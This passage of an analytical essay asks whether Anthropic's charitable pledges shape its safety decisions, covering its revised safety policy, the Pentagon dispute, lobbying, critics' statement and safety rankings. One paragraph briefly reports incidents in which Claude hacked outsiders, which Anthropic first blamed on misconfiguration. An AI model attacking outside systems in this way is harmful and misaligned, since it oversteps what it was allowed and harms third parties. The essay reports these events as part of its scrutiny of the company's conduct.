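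Other people suspected political pressure. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* notes that the change came on the same day as news that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestricted use of Claude. CNN's Duffy and Eadicicco reported that the change was unrelated to Hegseth's demand. A safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned that month and complained of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). He may have meant commercial pressure, but the phrase is too vague to be strong evidence of it.

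Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, partly because the company must now publish its reasons for going ahead.

The revision also gave people without shares more say. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report. This is sensible because shareholders have a strong reason to accept that argument, and the trustees own no shares. In April the company also let the trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

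### Building AI that improves itself

Anthropic's leaders warn about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while their company works towards it. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) traces the company's interest to a leaked 2023 presentation, which offered investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

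The commercial motive is clear, because a company that can speed up its own research may pull ahead of its competitors. Amodei offers a different explanation, which he calls the "race to the top". He thinks Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if its models are among the best. He also regards several items on Calvin's list as ordinary business, including deals for $500 billion of computing power.

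Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The founders' charitable gifts alone could not save nearly enough lives to make up for a risk that large. A founder who shared Hubinger's estimate could defend building faster only if they believed that Anthropic's speed adds almost nothing to the danger or reduces it. That may be true, but founders who hold shares also have a financial reason to believe it.

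One episode looks more like the unnoticed bias that psychologists describe. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepts that the company could have handled it better. The explanation suited Anthropic, though someone with no stake in the company could also have misread the incidents early on.

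### Decisions that cost Anthropic money

Two days after the policy revision, Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's sales to defence contractors as well. xAI had agreed that week to supply its models for classified military work.

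The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* argues that refusing was Anthropic's "only option" because the company had built its reputation on safety. If that is right, Anthropic might have lost more by giving in, as customers and staff left, than the government could take away. The refusal would then be weak evidence that its leaders put safety ahead of the share price, even though it carried a commercial risk.

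Amodei's list also includes delaying the release of a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and blocking many questions about biology. The biology filters annoy some paying customers, but Amodei says Anthropic has caught people who may have been trying to make weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on the list were expensive, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

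Amodei also counts the gift of 5% of the company's shares to the Public Benefit Fund. The gift was costly, but it is not evidence of whether charitable commitments improve or worsen safety decisions, because it is itself a charitable commitment.

Letting METR's evaluators into the company was a different kind of risk, since METR published an awkward finding shortly before the share sale. But a mostly favourable review could also reassure investors and regulators.

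The call for a slowdown had support well beyond the executives. In July, 1,134 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement in favour of creating ways to slow AI development deliberately. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, about a tenth of its staff, and 330 at OpenAI. Dario Amodei signed it and made his own appeal in September. Owning shares and pledging them to charity did not stop these people from asking for something that could reduce the value of those shares.

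However, signing a statement requires little sacrifice until governments act on it. A leading company might gain from a slowdown that stopped its competitors from catching up. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says that if Anthropic is serious, it should stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and push for laws that make its competitors stop too. Stopping alone would show its commitment through a far greater sacrifice, but Anthropic believes this would let less careful companies take the lead.

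Anthropic's leaders dropped the promise to pause and defied the Pentagon within the same week, so a change in how many shares they held cannot explain why they acted differently in the two cases. How much the company stood to lose might explain it. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading companies during a long pause, but it kept that place after most of its sacrifices. This pattern fits a company that protects its share price whenever the potential loss is large enough, but it also fits Amodei's theory that Anthropic can do good only if it is among the leading companies.

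### Spending on AI laws

Political spending is harder to classify because the same law could both make AI safer and benefit Anthropic financially. Anthropic (2026) announced the first half of its $40 million for Public First Action on 12 February. The group campaigns for AI companies to be more open about risks, for limits on exports of AI chips, and for rules against the use of AI in biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposes attempts by Congress to override state AI laws without passing stronger safeguards.

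Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025. Anthropic replies that good rules would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also wants the transparency rules to cover only developers of the most powerful models. That weakens the usual argument about capture, which is that a big company supports expensive rules because its small competitors cannot afford to follow them.

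Other parts of its programme suit Anthropic better. Limits on chip exports would hold back its Chinese competitors. Calvin also thinks the company's leaked draft bill would have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

Anthropic's record on California legislation is also mixed. According to the Future of Life Institute, it refused to support a major safety bill in 2024 until legislators removed important provisions. Amodei says the company argued a year later for a stronger version of SB 53, a transparency law, than the one that passed.

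The size of the donation is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. At the offer price, $40 million was less than 0.003% of the company's value. A law that reduced that value by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion, or 375 times as much. The rules Anthropic supports are therefore more informative than the amount it spends. A strict rule could bind Anthropic and still make its shares more valuable if it hurt competitors more or made customers trust AI, so Anthropic's critics and supporters could both be right.

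### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings, weakening its safety promises and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". About 430 people had signed it by the following evening, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*.

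The signatories include both safety researchers and people who want to build AI as fast as possible, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart also signed. The group's breadth makes it hard to dismiss as one faction, but some members have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

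The charge about self-improving AI is the strongest, because Anthropic's own warnings and prospectus support it. Anthropic did weaken its promises, but the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair, since the company published the new policy with a long explanation. Whether its lobbying was self-serving depends on the bill.

The statement doesn't mention the founders' pledge, but it ends with an accusation that Anthropic is trying to gain power "in the name of the greater good". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Large charitable pledges could make it easier for a company to convince itself of this, because they give people inside the company another reason to think its success is good for the world.

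Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed even though MIRI had recently received an offer of money from a fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. Readers cannot tell from the list how many others stayed silent. Hendrycks says some groups did so because they feared for their funding.

Amodei had answered most of these charges in his reply to Calvin a few weeks earlier. He defended the new safety policy as necessary for flexibility and accepted that Anthropic had made some mistakes, including in how it handled the draft bill. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day.

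### How do other companies compare?

The Future of Life Institute regularly grades AI companies on safety. Its Summer 2026 index gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both received a D+ for their plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Meta fourth and xAI seventh, and gave xAI and two other companies failing grades.

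The two companies with the closest ties to charity appear to be the safest, but the people who control the companies ranked lower on safety have also made charitable promises.

| Company | Charitable commitment | Place in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders' pledge of 80%, employees' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund | First |
| OpenAI | A charity received 26% of the company in 2025 | Grade of C, below Anthropic |
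| Google DeepMind | No comparable pledge by the founders of its parent company, Alphabet | Third in the previous edition, in December 2025 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg and his wife promised 99% of their shares in 2015 | Fourth, up from sixth |
| xAI | Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012 | Seventh, down from fourth |

Google DeepMind comes closest to having no charitable commitment, and it ranked above both Meta and xAI in December 2025. Within about half a year, Meta and xAI had moved in opposite directions. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk had made a major new pledge, so something other than charity must explain most of that change.

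The index covers too few companies to isolate the effect of a pledge, even if the pledges were easier to compare. Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they worried about AI, and people with such worries may also be more inclined to give money away. The company might have earned the same C+ if its founders had pledged nothing. Comparing Anthropic before and after the pledge would not help much either, because some of the giving was planned before Dario Amodei publicised the pledge in January 2026. Karnofsky had disclosed his wife's plan to give away 80% of her shares before he joined the company a year earlier.

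The index also grades policies, disclosures and safety practices rather than decisions made under pressure, so a company could score well by publishing detailed reports and still release a model too soon. Mistral, a French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

The Future of Life Institute has ties to both Anthropic and its critics. Tallinn co-founded the institute, but its chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Aguirre, signed the statement against Anthropic. Its leaders evidently believe that a company can be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe, so Anthropic's top grade does not contradict the statement.

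Competition explains more of this record than charity does. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. They did so despite having very different owners. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, also feared that competition could push even a careful company to take greater risks.

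Commercial pressure therefore influenced at least one major safety decision, since Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. The record contains no evidence that the charitable pledges added to that pressure or relieved it. The pledges did not stop Anthropic's leaders from taking some expensive precautions or from abandoning the company's most expensive promise. But with so few cases, an effect large enough to matter in a close decision could go unnoticed.

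A better test may become possible after the lockup ends in 2027. Some employees will give shares to charities that sell them at once, and others to charities that keep them and so still depend on the share price. Anthropic could ask both groups of employees to judge the same ambiguous safety evidence before and after the gifts. If the second group became more lenient than the first, the charities' stake would be a likely cause.
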